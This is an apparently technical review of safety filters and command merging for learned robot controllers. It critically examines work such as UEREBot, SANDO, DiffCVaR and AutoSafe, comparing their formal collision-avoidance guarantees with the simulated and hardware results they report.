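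The real drone flew a 15-metre indoor course in four layouts at three target speeds, ten times each. The reported failures were one flight at 5 metres per second and three at 7, all in the two most cluttered layouts. Outdoors, a version trained for higher speeds and sparser obstacles averaged 7 metres per second over more than 35 metres of forest. Zhang and colleagues report no real flights with the filter off, so it's unclear how many collisions the filter prevented.

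### How far "provably safe" goes

Zhang and colleagues say that their filter projects commands onto a "provably safe set". Barrier functions do support a proof, but only for a drone that executes each commanded acceleration immediately, knows exactly where the obstacles are, and starts in a state from which it can meet the barrier condition. A real quadrotor has to tilt before it can brake, and this one sees only what is in front of its camera.

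In 100 simulated flights among dense moving obstacles, the success rate was 64%. Most failures involved obstacles approaching from the camera's blind spots, because the filter can't react to a point the camera hasn't detected. The filter's formula also appears to use only the drone's own velocity, which treats every obstacle as stationary. However, the real drone avoided an obstacle moving at 0.5 metres per second in all ten flights.

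Correcting commands with a quadratic program doesn't guarantee a safe flight, even if the program always has a solution. *CALOS* by Cesareo, Mengozzi and colleagues (2026) uses such a program to stop a simulated quadrotor from tilting more than 60 degrees. If the program has no solution, the software applies the policy's uncorrected command, within the motors' limits. The program always had a solution in their tests, but when the drone started far from its planned path, it rolled to as much as 99.9 degrees and broke the limit for up to nine steps in a row. This may be partly because the program doesn't include the motors' limits. The drone never broke the roll limit when it started normally on the training path.

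A filter can also work without a proof of safety. In *SIGN*, Yan, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the probability of a collision from a depth image and a command. When the prediction exceeds 50%, the software slows the drone and turns it toward a safer direction. If five corrections aren't enough, the drone stops moving forward and rotates on the spot.

With this filter, a simulated drone made 90 flights among poles, using a simple rule that steered it toward the goal at 0.25 metres per second. It succeeded in 87 flights, and inaccurate predictions were the main cause of the three failures. This is a good result, but at that speed the drone has far more time to react than one flying at 7 metres per second.

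### Correcting the observations instead

A filter that relies on wrong positions can approve a dangerous command. Satellite positioning can be tens of metres off among tall buildings, and an attacker can falsify it. Zongo and Wei (2026) studied this problem in *Runtime Safety Filtering for Learned Small UAS Separation Policies under GNSS Degradation*. They simulated about 65 delivery drones per episode on crossing and merging routes. Once a second, a learned policy commanded each drone to slow down, hold its speed or speed up. They defined a near mid-air collision as two drones coming within 100 metres of each other.

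The simulated errors reached 60 metres along each horizontal axis and 2 metres per second in speed, and always made the traffic look safer than it was. Zongo and Wei compared two filters that both start by calculating the most dangerous traffic situation consistent with the reported positions.

The action filter checks the policy's command against a barrier condition for one-second steps:

hₖ₊₁ ≥ (1 − γ)hₖ

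With γ = 0.2, a positive margin may shrink by at most a fifth per step. If a command fails this check, the filter replaces it with the closest command that passes. The observation filter instead gives the policy the worst-case positions and speeds, and doesn't check the command the policy then chooses.

The action filter made no measurable difference to safety. The observation filter reduced near mid-air collisions from an average of 0.24 per episode to 0.02, a cut of about 90%.

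At least one command almost always passed the action filter's check, so a lack of safe commands doesn't explain the difference. At its most cautious setting, the action filter overrode every decision when the positioning errors were small, and still didn't improve safety. Zongo and Wei attribute this to the check covering only the next second, while the policy has learned to resolve conflicts over many steps. Overriding a command can interrupt a manoeuvre that would have worked. The check also assumes that the other drones hold their speed.

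When positioning was accurate, the observation filter raised near mid-air collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode, because the policy reacted to dangers that didn't exist. The designer also has to estimate how large the positioning errors might be. When the filter allowed for only a tenth of the maximum error, it gave little protection against moderate or severe degradation.

Zongo and Wei point out that the action filter has a formal guarantee, which a regulator might require, while the observation filter depends entirely on how the policy responds. But the guarantee helped little in practice in this test. The result doesn't rule out action filters in general, since this one used a hand-designed barrier, had only three commands to choose from, and corrected a policy that had trained without it.

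### Training through the filter

*DiffCVaR* makes the filter part of training. The software can calculate how a small change in the policy's output would alter the solution of the quadratic program, so the policy learns from the results of its corrected commands. The policy outputs a command, a risk level β, and an extra margin for each obstacle, so it can be more cautious in more dangerous surroundings.

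Wang and colleagues tested this on a simulated wheeled robot crossing a 12-by-12-metre area with 20 moving obstacles that didn't cooperate. Each obstacle could continue ahead or swerve to either side, so the robot couldn't know how quickly its margin would shrink. Let H = dh/dt + αh, which must be at least zero under the ordinary barrier condition. The filter instead looks at the worst β share of possible outcomes and requires the average of H over those outcomes to be at least zero. This average is called the conditional value at risk, or CVaR. For a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the requirement is

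μ − kσ ≥ 0, where k = φ(Φ⁻¹(β))/β

Here φ is the density of the standard normal distribution, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of its cumulative distribution function. Lowering β from 0.5 to 0.05 raises k from about 0.8 to about 2.1, so the robot needs a much larger margin for uncertainty. The filter applies the requirement separately to each way an obstacle might move.

Each row of the table covers 500 test runs.

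| Version | Runs with a collision | Successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| Learned risk levels and margins | 2.6% | 97.0% |
| Fixed risk levels, learned margins | 7.6% | 92.0% |
| Fixed risk levels and margins | 14.4% | 84.8% |
| No safety layer | 19.6% | 80.4% |

Most of the improvement came from letting the policy adjust its caution. The version with no safety layer appears to have been trained without one, so its 19.6% doesn't show what would happen if the layer failed in use. A policy that had come to depend on the layer might do worse.

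Adding a filter after training helped less. It reduced the collision rate of a simpler policy from 41.8% to 35.0%, although that policy started from a much higher rate.

The paper leaves unclear how much the safety layer slows the drone. In the comparison above, the full system took an average of 14.4 seconds to reach its goal, against 6.4 seconds without the safety layer. Another table gives 6.9 seconds for what seems to be the same full system in the same setting.

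The formal guarantee is much weaker than the test results. Wang and colleagues allow a total risk of 0.5 in each 0.1-second step. At that level, even their tighter formula guarantees only about a 10% chance of getting through one second without a collision. The guarantee also requires an accurate model of how the obstacles might move, which the simulator supplied. When no command meets every constraint, the software relaxes the constraints to get a solution. The low collision rate is good evidence that the method works in this simulation, but the proof doesn't explain why the rate is so low.

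### Why use a learned policy at all?

If safety depends on a model and a filter, a sceptic may ask why the drone needs a learned policy. A conventional planner can calculate a collision-free path directly. Kondo, Tordesillas and colleagues (2026) describe one from MIT in *SANDO*. It plans in four steps:

1. A tracker estimates the position and size of each moving obstacle from laser or depth-camera data.
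2. A search finds a rough route toward the goal, preferring space away from obstacles.
3. The planner divides the next few moments into short intervals and enlarges each obstacle by the farthest it could move by the end of each interval. An obstacle with a top speed of 1 metre per second grows by 0.2 metres for an interval ending in 0.2 seconds, and by 1 metre for one ending in a second.
4. An optimiser fits a smooth path through the remaining free space, within limits on the drone's speed, acceleration and jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes).

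This typically takes 18 to 36 milliseconds on the drone's onboard computer. If the planner can't find a new path, the drone continues along the previous one.

Enlarging obstacles separately for each interval of the path leaves the drone more room to fly than assuming the worst case for the whole path. In the most crowded simulation, this raised the success rate from 30% to 100%.

Kondo and colleagues prove that a planned path is collision-free until it ends, under several assumptions. Obstacles must stay below a known speed, and errors in their estimated position and size must stay within set limits. The drone must follow the path exactly, and any untracked obstacle must start in space the drone hasn't observed. The proof doesn't guarantee that the planner will find another path in time.

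When given the obstacles' true positions, SANDO succeeded in all 30 simulated flights among up to 200 obstacles, about two-thirds of them moving. Using only a simulated depth camera, it had best success rates of 80%, 60% and 40% in the easy, medium and hard environments, with ten flights per setting. The main cause of the drop was late detection of obstacles, so a planner with a safety proof depends on sensing as much as a learned policy with a safety filter does.

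The real drone completed 18 flights without a collision, 12 of them among moving obstacles. In the flights where Kondo and colleagues could measure it, the error in the obstacle's position averaged 0.29 to 0.43 metres, but the planner allowed for only 0.3. The drone also strayed from its planned path. The researchers acknowledge that SANDO's collision-avoidance guarantee does not strictly hold on the hardware. The summary of the New Atlas article *MIT's drone brain neutralizes hazards in disaster zones* (Kardoudi, 2026) leaves out these limitations and describes SANDO as "guaranteeing collision avoidance".

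SANDO still has an advantage over Zhang and colleagues' filter because its assumptions are explicit and its optimiser accounts for the drone's acceleration limits. An operator can measure the tracking error and enlarge the safety buffer, though the drone then flies more conservatively.

The best argument for a learned policy is its speed in dense clutter. Zhang and colleagues attribute Ego-Planner's failures above 3 metres per second to the time it takes to map and replan. At 7 metres per second, a drone travels 13 to 25 centimetres while SANDO calculates a new path, but only 7 centimetres between the learned policy's commands.

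But Ego-Planner dates from 2020, and newer planners are faster. In *MIGHTY*, Kondo, Wu and colleagues (2025) report real flights at up to 6.7 metres per second, not far below the learned policy's 7.5. Neither Zhang and colleagues nor the SANDO team tested the other's system, and their courses were too different to compare success rates directly, so it is unclear whether the learned policy would still outperform the best current planners.

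## Merging navigation and evasion commands in a walking robot: UEREBot

A safety filter corrects the command of a single policy, usually by slowing the robot or turning it away from an obstacle. That may not be enough when someone throws a ball at the robot and it needs to make a quick, deliberate dodge. *UEREBot* (Xu and colleagues, 2026) is a control system for a four-legged robot that must walk to a goal over uneven ground while avoiding fast-moving objects. It has separate policies for walking and dodging. A learned module merges their commands, and a safety filter checks the result.

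The robot is a Unitree Go2. Each command consists of a forward speed, a sideways speed and a turning rate, and a separate locomotion controller converts these into leg movements.

### One control cycle

Suppose the robot is walking down a corridor when a ball comes flying at it. The system responds in five steps:

1. A planner chooses a path from a fixed set of short candidates. It discards those that cross impassable ground or a static obstacle, and those that would immediately bring the robot too close to a moving one. A network then ranks the rest. The planner updates the path 10 to 20 times a second.
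2. Fifty times a second, the planner also predicts where the ball will be at the next update and calculates a threat score, a single number for how urgent the danger is.
3. The navigation policy issues a velocity command that follows the path, and the reflex policy issues one that moves the robot away from the ball.
4. The merging module combines the two commands, giving more influence to the reflex policy as the threat score rises.
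5. A filter based on control barrier functions checks the merged command. It changes the command if the robot would get too close to a static obstacle or to the most threatening moving one.

The navigation policy is rewarded for making progress along the path, staying near it, keeping the body level and saving energy. The reflex policy is rewarded for clearance from the most threatening object and penalized for moving closer to it. Its reward also includes terms for balance, energy use and recovering its posture, but none for reaching the goal or avoiding walls and furniture.

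UEREBot's threat score comes from a network trained on the robot's clearance, its motion relative to the obstacle, and whether the situation is about to get worse. Xu, Sima and colleagues (2025), in *APREBot*, used an explicit formula for an earlier robot, which in simplified form is

T = w × v/D + (1 − w) × (r/D)ᵞ

Here D is the distance to the obstacle, v is the speed at which it is approaching, and r is a safety radius. The weight w balances speed against closeness, and γ sets how sharply the threat rises at short range. (The published formula reverses the sign of v, so taken literally it would count only obstacles that are moving away.)

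With w = 0.5, r = 0.5 metres and γ = 2, a ball 3 metres away and approaching at 3 metres per second scores 0.51, and a person standing still half a metre away scores 0.50. A measure based only on time to collision would treat the person as no threat.

### What the merging module learns

UEREBot's designers trained the navigation and reflex policies first and then froze them, so that only the merging module learned to coordinate the two. The main term in its reward is

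r = (1 − g) exp(−k₁‖u − u_nav‖²) + g exp(−k₂‖u − u_refl‖²)

Here u is the merged command, and u_nav and u_refl are the commands from the navigation and reflex policies. The threat score, converted to a scale from 0 to 1, is g. The constants k₁ and k₂ set how quickly the reward falls as the merged command moves away from each policy's command. The reward depends only on closeness to the navigation command at g = 0 and only on closeness to the reflex command at g = 1.

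Suppose the navigation policy commands 1 metre per second forward and the reflex policy commands 0.6, with both constants equal to 1. The reward is highest at about 0.9 metres per second when g = 0.25, and at about 0.7 when g = 0.75. So when the two commands are this similar, the module learns something close to a weighted average. APREBot calculates such an average directly, with a weight that rises with the threat.

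Two more terms reward small changes between successive commands and a level body. None of the three terms includes collisions, so how much the module favours safety depends on the threat score. If the score is too low, the robot keeps walking. The module also doesn't give safety strict priority, because the navigation command still affects the reward whenever g is below 1.

### Results in simulation

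The simulated robot crossed rooms and corridors with rough ground, slopes, steps, furniture and moving balls. An episode counted toward goal completion if the robot reached its goal without hitting a static obstacle, toward avoidance if it never hit a moving one, and toward full success if it met both conditions.

The comparison included Agile But Safe, which switches to a recovery policy when it predicts a failure, and CWS, a system for walking in confined spaces. The strongest competitor was *REASAN* (Yuan, Cao and colleagues, 2025), which passes each navigation command through a learned safety policy.

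| System | Goal completion | Avoidance | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| UEREBot | 80% | 81% | 74% |
| REASAN | 84% | 61% | 54% |
| Agile But Safe | 81% | 56% | 50% |
| CWS | 83% | 47% | 41% |

UEREBot collided with moving obstacles in 19% of episodes, about half of REASAN's 39%. Its goal completion was 4 points lower, but results varied by about 5 points between runs, so that difference may be due to chance. Every system avoided fewer obstacles as the obstacles moved faster, though UEREBot maintained its performance up to higher obstacle speeds than the others.

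The three rates also show that UEREBot failed at both goal completion and avoidance in about 13% of episodes, at only goal completion in 7%, and at only avoidance in 6%. The failures may overlap because a collision can stop the robot from finishing its walk.

All four systems used the same robot model and random seeds, but they were not equally suited to the test. Yuan and colleagues trained REASAN's safety policy with up to three moving obstacles, and they acknowledge that its laser scanner struggles with fast objects. They also left uneven ground to future work, but the terrain was probably not REASAN's main problem, since it had the highest goal completion in the comparison. In Yuan and colleagues' own tests, a real Go2 had no collisions while walking among static obstacles and people. UEREBot's lead is therefore good evidence that it handles fast objects better, but weaker evidence about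 ordinary navigation.

Two other results call for caution because they cover only fully successful episodes. UEREBot's path efficiency, the length of the shortest path divided by the distance the robot walked, was 82%, compared with 77% for the best competitor. Its minimum clearance from moving obstacles averaged 17 centimetres, compared with 12 for REASAN.

Leaving out the failures makes every system look safer than it was, because the clearance figures exclude all the collisions. This doesn't necessarily favour UEREBot over the others, since UEREBot succeeded in more episodes and its averages may include difficult ones that the other systems failed.

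### Merging compared with switching

UEREBot's designers also removed or replaced one component at a time in simulation.

| Version | Goal completion | Avoidance | Full success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 80% | 81% | 74% |
| Hard switching instead of merging | 74% | 71% | 63% |
| No filter | 74% | 79% | 68% |
| No prediction of obstacle motion | 78% | 75% | 69% |

Replacing the merging module with a hard switch caused the largest drop, from 74% to 63%. The designers attribute the drop to sudden changes in the command, which could make the robot lose its balance and fall. A dwell time or hysteresis, which other systems use to prevent rapid switching, might have made these changes less frequent, but each remaining switch could still have been abrupt.

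Merging explains only part of UEREBot's lead over REASAN. With hard switching instead of merging, UEREBot's full-success rate was still 9 points higher than REASAN's, so roughly half of the 20-point gap must come from UEREBot's other components or its training.

Without the filter, full success fell to 68%. Avoidance of moving obstacles barely changed, but goal completion fell by 6 points because the reflex policy sometimes dodged a ball and ran into a static obstacle. The drop in full success is about as large as the variation between runs, so the filter's benefit is less certain than that of merging.

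The closest comparison on a physical robot comes from APREBot, which dodged people, balls and sticks but didn't have to walk to a goal. It avoided 78.7% of obstacles with merging based on the threat score and 72.9% with a fixed trigger based on time to collision. Xu and colleagues base these rates on 50 trials, so the difference is about three trials and could easily be chance. The fixed trigger also used a different measure of danger, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of merging.

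Merging seemed to make the successful dodges gentler. The robot averaged 640 joules per dodge, compared with 770 with the fixed trigger, and started dodging earlier.

Another argument for merging commands is that sensor errors can trigger a switch between them at the wrong time. *Robust Global–Local Behavior Arbitration via Continuous Command Fusion Under LiDAR Errors* (Elgouhary and El-Wakeel, 2026) makes this argument for a simulated race car. The car's software uses a learned weight to blend the commands of a path-following controller and an obstacle-avoiding one, and smooths the weight over time.

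Without added sensor errors, the car overtook a slower opponent in all ten races. When Elgouhary and El-Wakeel added false readings of nearby obstacles, its performance declined more slowly than that of a planner that tests several possible paths. They didn't test a version that switches between the same two controllers instead of blending them, so it is unclear how much the blending helped.

### Why the real robot still collides

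UEREBot reports 200 trials on a real Go2, indoors and outdoors. People threw balls at the robot, walked quickly toward it and poked sticks at it from close range. Goal completion was 75%, avoidance was 70%, and full success was 64%.

The robot therefore collided with a moving object in about 60 trials. With 200 trials, the true avoidance rate under these conditions could plausibly be from 63% to 76%. The paper doesn't break the results down by type of object, and it reports no hardware trials of hard switching or a competing system.

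Some collisions happen because the robot has too little time to move. In *REBot*, Xu, Hao and colleagues (2025) tested an earlier reflex policy on a simulated robot that started from a standstill. The robot avoided 5% of obstacles when it had less than half a second to react, 65% when it had 0.5 to 1.5 seconds, and 81% when it had more time.

On a real robot, REBot avoided 56% of obstacles even though a motion-capture system accurately tracked their positions. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to delays, the motors' behaviour and variations in ground friction.

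UEREBot's simulated training included delays of up to 0.06 seconds. In 0.06 seconds, a ball moving at 4 metres per second travels 24 centimetres, which is more than the average clearance in successful simulated episodes. UEREBot predicts the ball's motion only one update ahead, or about 8 centimetres at that speed. On the real robot, limited onboard computing power added to the delay.

UEREBot also has to estimate the ball's position and velocity with its own laser scanner and camera. Noise, missing measurements and brief obstructions can make these estimates unreliable. The threat score, the reflex policy and the filter all depend on them, so one bad estimate can affect all three. The filter is then a poor backup for the reflex policy, because both may fail at the same time.

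The filter is the only part of UEREBot that imposes a hard constraint, but that constraint works only if the robot can carry out a command that satisfies it. Suppose the ball is 1 metre away and flying straight at the robot at 4 metres per second. If the required clearance is 0.4 metres, the margin h is 0.6 metres. With α = 1, the barrier condition dh/dt ≥ −αh lets the distance shrink by at most 0.6 metres per second, so the robot would have to retreat at 3.4 metres per second.

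That is probably too fast for a Go2. Yuan and colleagues trained theirs to follow commands of up to 2.5 metres per second. Raising α to 5 would reduce the required retreat speed to 1 metre per second, but that speed would rise to 3 metres per second by the time the ball was 60 centimetres away.

A sidestep might still save the robot, but if h measures only the distance to the ball, the sidestep fails the filter's test because it doesn't immediately reduce how fast the ball approaches. Such a filter is much better suited to keeping a robot away from a wall than to dodging a ball.

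Even for static obstacles, UEREBot's filter depends on a map made before the robot sets off. If someone moves a chair into the corridor afterward, the map won't show it. The designers say they haven't yet tested the system in unknown spaces.

### When the average command hits the post

Merging can also cause a collision that neither policy would cause alone. Suppose the robot is walking forward at 1 metre per second toward a post 2 metres away. The navigation policy steers left at 0.5 metres per second because the goal is on that side. The reflex policy steers right at the same speed to avoid a ball coming from the left. Either command would take the robot past the post, but averaging them cancels the sideways motion and the robot walks into it.

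The weights don't have to be exactly equal for this to happen. If the robot needs to be 0.4 metres to one side when it reaches the post, any constant weight on the reflex command between 0.3 and 0.7 causes a collision. The danger is greatest at medium threat, when neither policy's command clearly outweighs the other.

UEREBot's merging module might learn to avoid the average, depending on the constants in its reward. In this example, with g = 0.5 and both constants at 1, the average command earns a reward of 0.78, while either policy's command earns 0.68. With both constants at 4, the average earns only 0.37 and either policy's command earns 0.51, so the reward favors choosing one policy's command. But the reward doesn't include the post, and its term for smooth commands discourages a sudden change from left to right if the threat rises along the way.

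The filter can prevent the collision if the post is on the map. With α = 1, it starts slowing the robot 1.4 metres from the post and keeps it at least 0.4 metres away, provided the robot follows its velocity commands closely.

However, the filter doesn't steer the robot around the post, because the smallest correction to a command aimed straight at the post is to reduce the forward speed. The robot slows almost to a stop in front of the post while the ball keeps coming. The filter's constraint for the ball may eventually push the robot to one side, but perhaps too late.

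Elgouhary and El-Wakeel's race car has a simpler safeguard that stops the car when something ahead is too close. This too can prevent a crash without getting the car past the obstacle.

Roboticists have long known that merging navigation and evasion commands can cause a collision. *Behavior-based Navigation of Mobile Robot in Unknown Environments Using Fuzzy Logic* (Nguyen, Phung and Tran, 2017) describes a robot whose avoidance behaviour commands a right turn while its goal-seeking behaviour commands a left turn. Combining the two commands can send the robot forward into the obstacle.

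One solution is to choose among actions instead of averaging them. In *DAMN* (Rosenblatt, 1997), each behaviour votes on possible actions, and an arbiter selects the one that best satisfies the robot's prioritised goals.

Voting solves the problem only if the avoidance behaviour votes strongly enough against going straight. Suppose the goal-seeking behaviour gives left 1 point, straight 0.7 and right 0, while the avoidance behaviour gives left 0, straight 0.7 and right 1. Straight wins with 1.4 points. If the avoidance behaviour instead gives straight −1, the total for straight falls to −0.3 and the robot turns.

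Nguyen and colleagues rank the behaviours in lexicographic order. With avoidance ranked first, the goal could affect which way the robot passes the post only if both ways were equally safe.

REASAN avoids averaging by connecting its policies in series. The safety policy receives the navigation command and the distances to surrounding obstacles, then outputs a single command. It can therefore learn to pass the post on one side, but it is trained with a collision penalty, which doesn't guarantee that it will.

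## Merging a learned action with a certified safe action: AutoSafe

UEREBot merges commands from two learned policies, and neither policy comes with a guarantee. AutoSafe, developed by Cao and colleagues, merges a learned action with one from a safety policy that provably keeps a model of the system within its limits. The executed action is

a = (1 − λ) a_task + λ a_safe

where λ is the safety policy's share of the command. This share grows as the system approaches the edge of its safe set and reaches 100% at the edge. The aim is to let a robot learn safely on real hardware.

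### The safe set

AutoSafe's safety policy is a fixed formula, a_safe = Fs, where s is the system's deviation from a chosen resting state and the matrix F sets how strongly the policy reacts to each part of that deviation. A Lyapunov function, V = sᵀPs, combines the deviation into one number. An optimiser chooses F and P together so that V never rises while the safety policy is in control, which means the system cannot leave the ellipsoid of states with V ≤ 1 during that time. The optimiser searches for the largest such ellipsoid that respects the limits on the state and the motors.

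Suppose a drone can move only along a line between two walls, each 2 metres from the centre. Its position is x, its velocity is v, and the safety policy commands an acceleration of −x − 2v. If V = (x² + v²)/4, then V changes at a rate of −v², which is never positive. A drone that starts with V ≤ 1 therefore stays within 2 metres of the centre while the safety policy is in control.

The safety margin is 1 − V. A drone 1 metre from the centre has a margin of 0.75 when hovering, 0.5 when moving at 1 metre per second, and 0.1 at about 1.6 metres per second.

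### How the safety policy takes over

AutoSafe calculates λ from the margin m, scaled to run from 1 deep inside the safe set to 0 at its boundary:

λ = (exp(p(1 − m)) − 1) / (exp(p) − 1)

At m = 1, the numerator is exp(0) − 1 = 0, so λ = 0 and the task policy has full control. At m = 0, the numerator equals the denominator, so λ = 1 and the safety policy has full control. The sharpness p determines how λ changes between these values of m.

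| Margin m | λ at p = 1 | λ at p = 4 | λ at p = 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.000004 |
| 0.3 | 0.59 | 0.29 | 0.0006 |
| 0.1 | 0.85 | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose the drone is 1 metre from the centre and flying toward the nearer wall, and the task policy commands an acceleration of 2 metres per second squared. With p = 4 and a speed of 1 metre per second, the safety policy commands −3 and the merged command is about 1.4, so the drone keeps speeding up, but less than the task policy commanded. At 1.6 metres per second, the safety policy commands −4.2 and has a much larger share, so the merged command is about −2.1 and the drone brakes.

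The network learns p along with the task policy and can choose a different value from 1 to 25 in each state. Training adjusts p to raise the return, so it can delay the takeover until the drone is very close to the boundary. At p = 25, AutoSafe behaves almost like a hard switch, but λ at the boundary itself is the same for every value of p.

AutoSafe also has a hard trigger that sets λ to 1, regardless of p, if its monitor detects an imminent violation. This is the Simplex rule, and it gives safety strict priority. Further inside the safe set, the task policy can trade some of the safety margin for reward.

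Merging can steer a robot between two safe routes and into an obstacle, as in UEREBot's case, but AutoSafe's basic safe set is a single ellipsoid that contains no obstacles. If a merged command pushes the drone to the ellipsoid's edge, the hard trigger takes over.

### Less exploration near the boundary

During training, the task policy randomly varies its actions to discover better ones, which is dangerous near the boundary. Merging multiplies the random part of the action by 1 − λ, so its variance is multiplied by (1 − λ)². At λ = 0.66, the standard deviation falls to 34% of its original value and the variance to about 11%. At the boundary, the executed action has no random part.

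Cao and colleagues use this effect to calculate how large λ must be for a given level of risk. Suppose the task policy's actions lead to an average margin of 0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.1, while the safe action leads to a margin of 0.4. The designer wants the margin to stay positive at two standard deviations below average, which allows a risk of about 2.3% if the margin is normally distributed. At λ = 0.2, the average margin rises to 0.16 and the standard deviation falls to 0.08, which just meets this condition.

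AutoSafe doesn't do this calculation in operation, because the spread of the margin is hard to estimate during training. The exponential formula reproduces only the calculation's general behaviour, with λ rising as the margin falls. The risk limit therefore doesn't apply to the actual controller, whose guarantee depends on the hard trigger.

### Why hard intervention can stall learning

AutoSafe takes over gradually because a hard switch can deprive the task policy of information it needs to learn. Suppose the drone is at the switching threshold, and the task policy proposes accelerating toward the wall at 1, 3 or 6 metres per second squared. The safety policy replaces all three proposals with the same braking command, so they lead to the same next state and reward. The critic, the network that estimates how good each action is, then has no basis for rating one above another. The task policy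 learns from differences in these ratings, so it can't learn that 1 was closer to a safe action than 6.

Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. They prove that it also affects filters that make the smallest possible correction. If such a filter caps the speed towards a wall at 1.5 metres per second, proposals of 2, 3 and 5 all become 1.5, and a perfectly accurate critic gives all three the same value.

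Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this problem by training a simulated cart to balance a pole with a safety filter running. Four of 10 runs never learned the task. Those runs ended with returns between 8 and 32, compared with about 136 for the others. In one of the failed runs, the filter turned 55% of the possible actions into a single action. The critic's ratings varied by less than 0.001 across the range of actions, while in a successful run they varied by 1.14.

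Merging keeps some of this information. If the task policy changes its proposal by one unit, the executed action changes by 1 − λ units. At λ = 0.12, 88% of the change reaches the executed action, and at λ = 0.66, 34% does. The critic can therefore distinguish better proposals from worse ones while the drone approaches the boundary. At the boundary, the proposal has no effect on the executed action, so aliasing returns whenever the hard trigger fires.

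The most common alternative is to subtract from the reward a penalty that grows with the size of the filter's correction, so that a proposal of 5 scores worse than a proposal of 2 even though the drone does the same thing. With a suitable penalty, all four of Kushwaha and Biron's failed runs learned the task fully. With a penalty weight about three times as large, one of them recovered only partly.

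*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) instead adds a training term that pulls the policy's proposed actions toward the filtered ones. *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL* (2026) trains the policy to imitate the safe actions that the robots executed, giving more weight to those that led to good results.

*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves that the best policy trained behind a perfect safety filter achieves as much reward as the best safe policy, provided that the same filter stays on after training. A perfect filter changes an action only if it would take the system out of the largest control-invariant safe set. In the paper's simulated tests, the filtered policies had no safety violations during training and matched or outperformed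 unfiltered ones.

This result leaves two possible sources of harm. The filter can be stricter than necessary, as any filter based on AutoSafe's ellipsoid probably is, or the training algorithm may fail to find the best policy even though one exists, as can happen with aliasing. Markgraf and colleagues found that aliasing did less harm when the learner treated the filter as part of its environment, possibly because an imperfect critic blurs the flat region enough to give it a slope.

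### When the task and the safety policy want different things

Cao and colleagues tested hard switching and AutoSafe on a simulated cart-pole. The cart had to stay within half a metre of the centre and keep its pole within 45 degrees of upright. The safety policy always steered the cart back to the centre, while the task policy had to balance the pole at 0, 0.1 or 0.2 metres from the centre. The two policies' goals differed more as this distance increased.

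With hard switching, the safety policy intervened less and less often at first. When the target was 0.1 or 0.2 metres away, interventions stopped declining after about 20,000 training steps. Around the same time, the critic's error rose sharply and the policy performed worse. AutoSafe performed better at all three targets, and its average λ kept falling as the task policy learned to stay safe without help.

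The learned sharpness also rose with the distance to the target. This makes sense because a safety policy that pulls the cart away from its target reduces the reward more the earlier it takes effect.

The test is good evidence that conflicting goals make hard switching worse, but it doesn't prove that aliasing is the reason. A hard switch also changes the cart's behaviour abruptly, which makes an action's outcome harder to predict, and Cao and colleagues suggest this contributes to the critic's errors. They also don't describe a penalty on interventions in the switching baseline. Such a penalty fixed Kushwaha and Biron's cart-pole runs, so it might have closed much of the gap here.

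### Results on four tasks

The main comparison covered four simulated tasks, with five training runs per method. Besides the cart-pole, the tasks were controlling a patient's blood glucose with insulin, flying a quadrotor to a target, and walking a four-legged robot over uneven ground to pick up and deliver a virtual package. Each cell in the table gives the average return, then the average number of violations. The violations appear to be totals for all of training, but the paper doesn't specify whether they count time steps or episodes.

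| Method | Cart-pole | Glucose | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoSafe | 477.7 / 0 | −131.2 / 0 | 740.8 / 0 | 2,015 / 0 |
| Hard switching | 384.5 / 0 | −124.0 / 0 | 17.5 / 50 | 1,881 / 0.2 |
| Barrier filter | 448.2 / 43.8 | −143.4 / 13.4 | 132.4 / 877 | 12.9 / 17,502 |
| AdaLam | 473.7 / 39.8 | −384.1 / 0 | 88.8 / 47,150 | 477 / 961 |
| Lagrangian training | 474.9 / 99.2 | −192.6 / 23.6 | 0.0 / 262,756 | 17.9 / 17,825 |
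| No safety method | 478.6 / 74.4 | −155.0 / 24.4 | 0.6 / 2,437 | 602 / 1,896 |

AutoSafe was the only method with no violations on any of the four tasks. On the cart-pole, its reward was also almost as high as that of training without a safety method.

The largest difference was on the quadrotor. It started 1.7 metres from its target and earned up to 1 point per step, depending on how close it was, for at most 1,000 steps. Hovering at the starting point for a whole episode would earn about 50 points, but hard switching earned only 17.5.

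Hard switching did slightly better than AutoSafe on glucose control. There was little to gain from learning on this task, because the safety policy alone scored about as well as either method. For the four-legged robot, AutoSafe's lead over hard switching was much smaller than the variation between runs.

The barrier filter's results are weak evidence about barrier filters in general. Cao and colleagues found that its quadratic program often had no solution near the boundary, and they acknowledge that more tuning might have helped. The barrier function probably made this worse, because it was just the distance to each limit, which isn't a valid barrier for a drone with momentum. A barrier that included the stopping distance would have made the comparison fairer.

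AutoSafe also took less time to choose an action on the quadrotor task: 3.6 milliseconds, compared with 8 for the barrier filter. Both fit within the 20 milliseconds between commands, though the difference could matter on a slower onboard computer.

### AdaLam: tuning the mixing weight for the task alone

AdaLam also executes a weighted average of a learned action and a safe one. Tian, Hamedmoghadam and colleagues introduced it as RL-AR in *Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Regularization for Safe Control of Critical Systems*. A network sets the safety policy's weight in each state. The weight starts close to 1, and training then adjusts it only to maximise the expected return.

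Tian and colleagues prove that the weight on the safety policy falls to 0 once the learned policy is optimal. This helps if the reward captures everything that matters, because an imperfect safety policy then no longer limits the system. But the method has no mechanism that returns control to the safety policy at the boundary, and the weight can fall too early if the critic overrates a dangerous action.

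AutoSafe also learns how to mix its actions by maximising return. Training can change AutoSafe's sharpness, but λ always reaches 1 at the boundary, whereas AdaLam's weight has no such fixed point.

Cao and colleagues reported about 47,000 violations for AdaLam in their quadrotor test and observed that violations rose dramatically as the safety policy's weight fell. The averages hide large differences between runs. AdaLam's mean return was 88.8 with a standard deviation of 198.1, which one run of about 444 and four runs near zero would produce. On the cart-pole, a single run appears to have caused all the violations.

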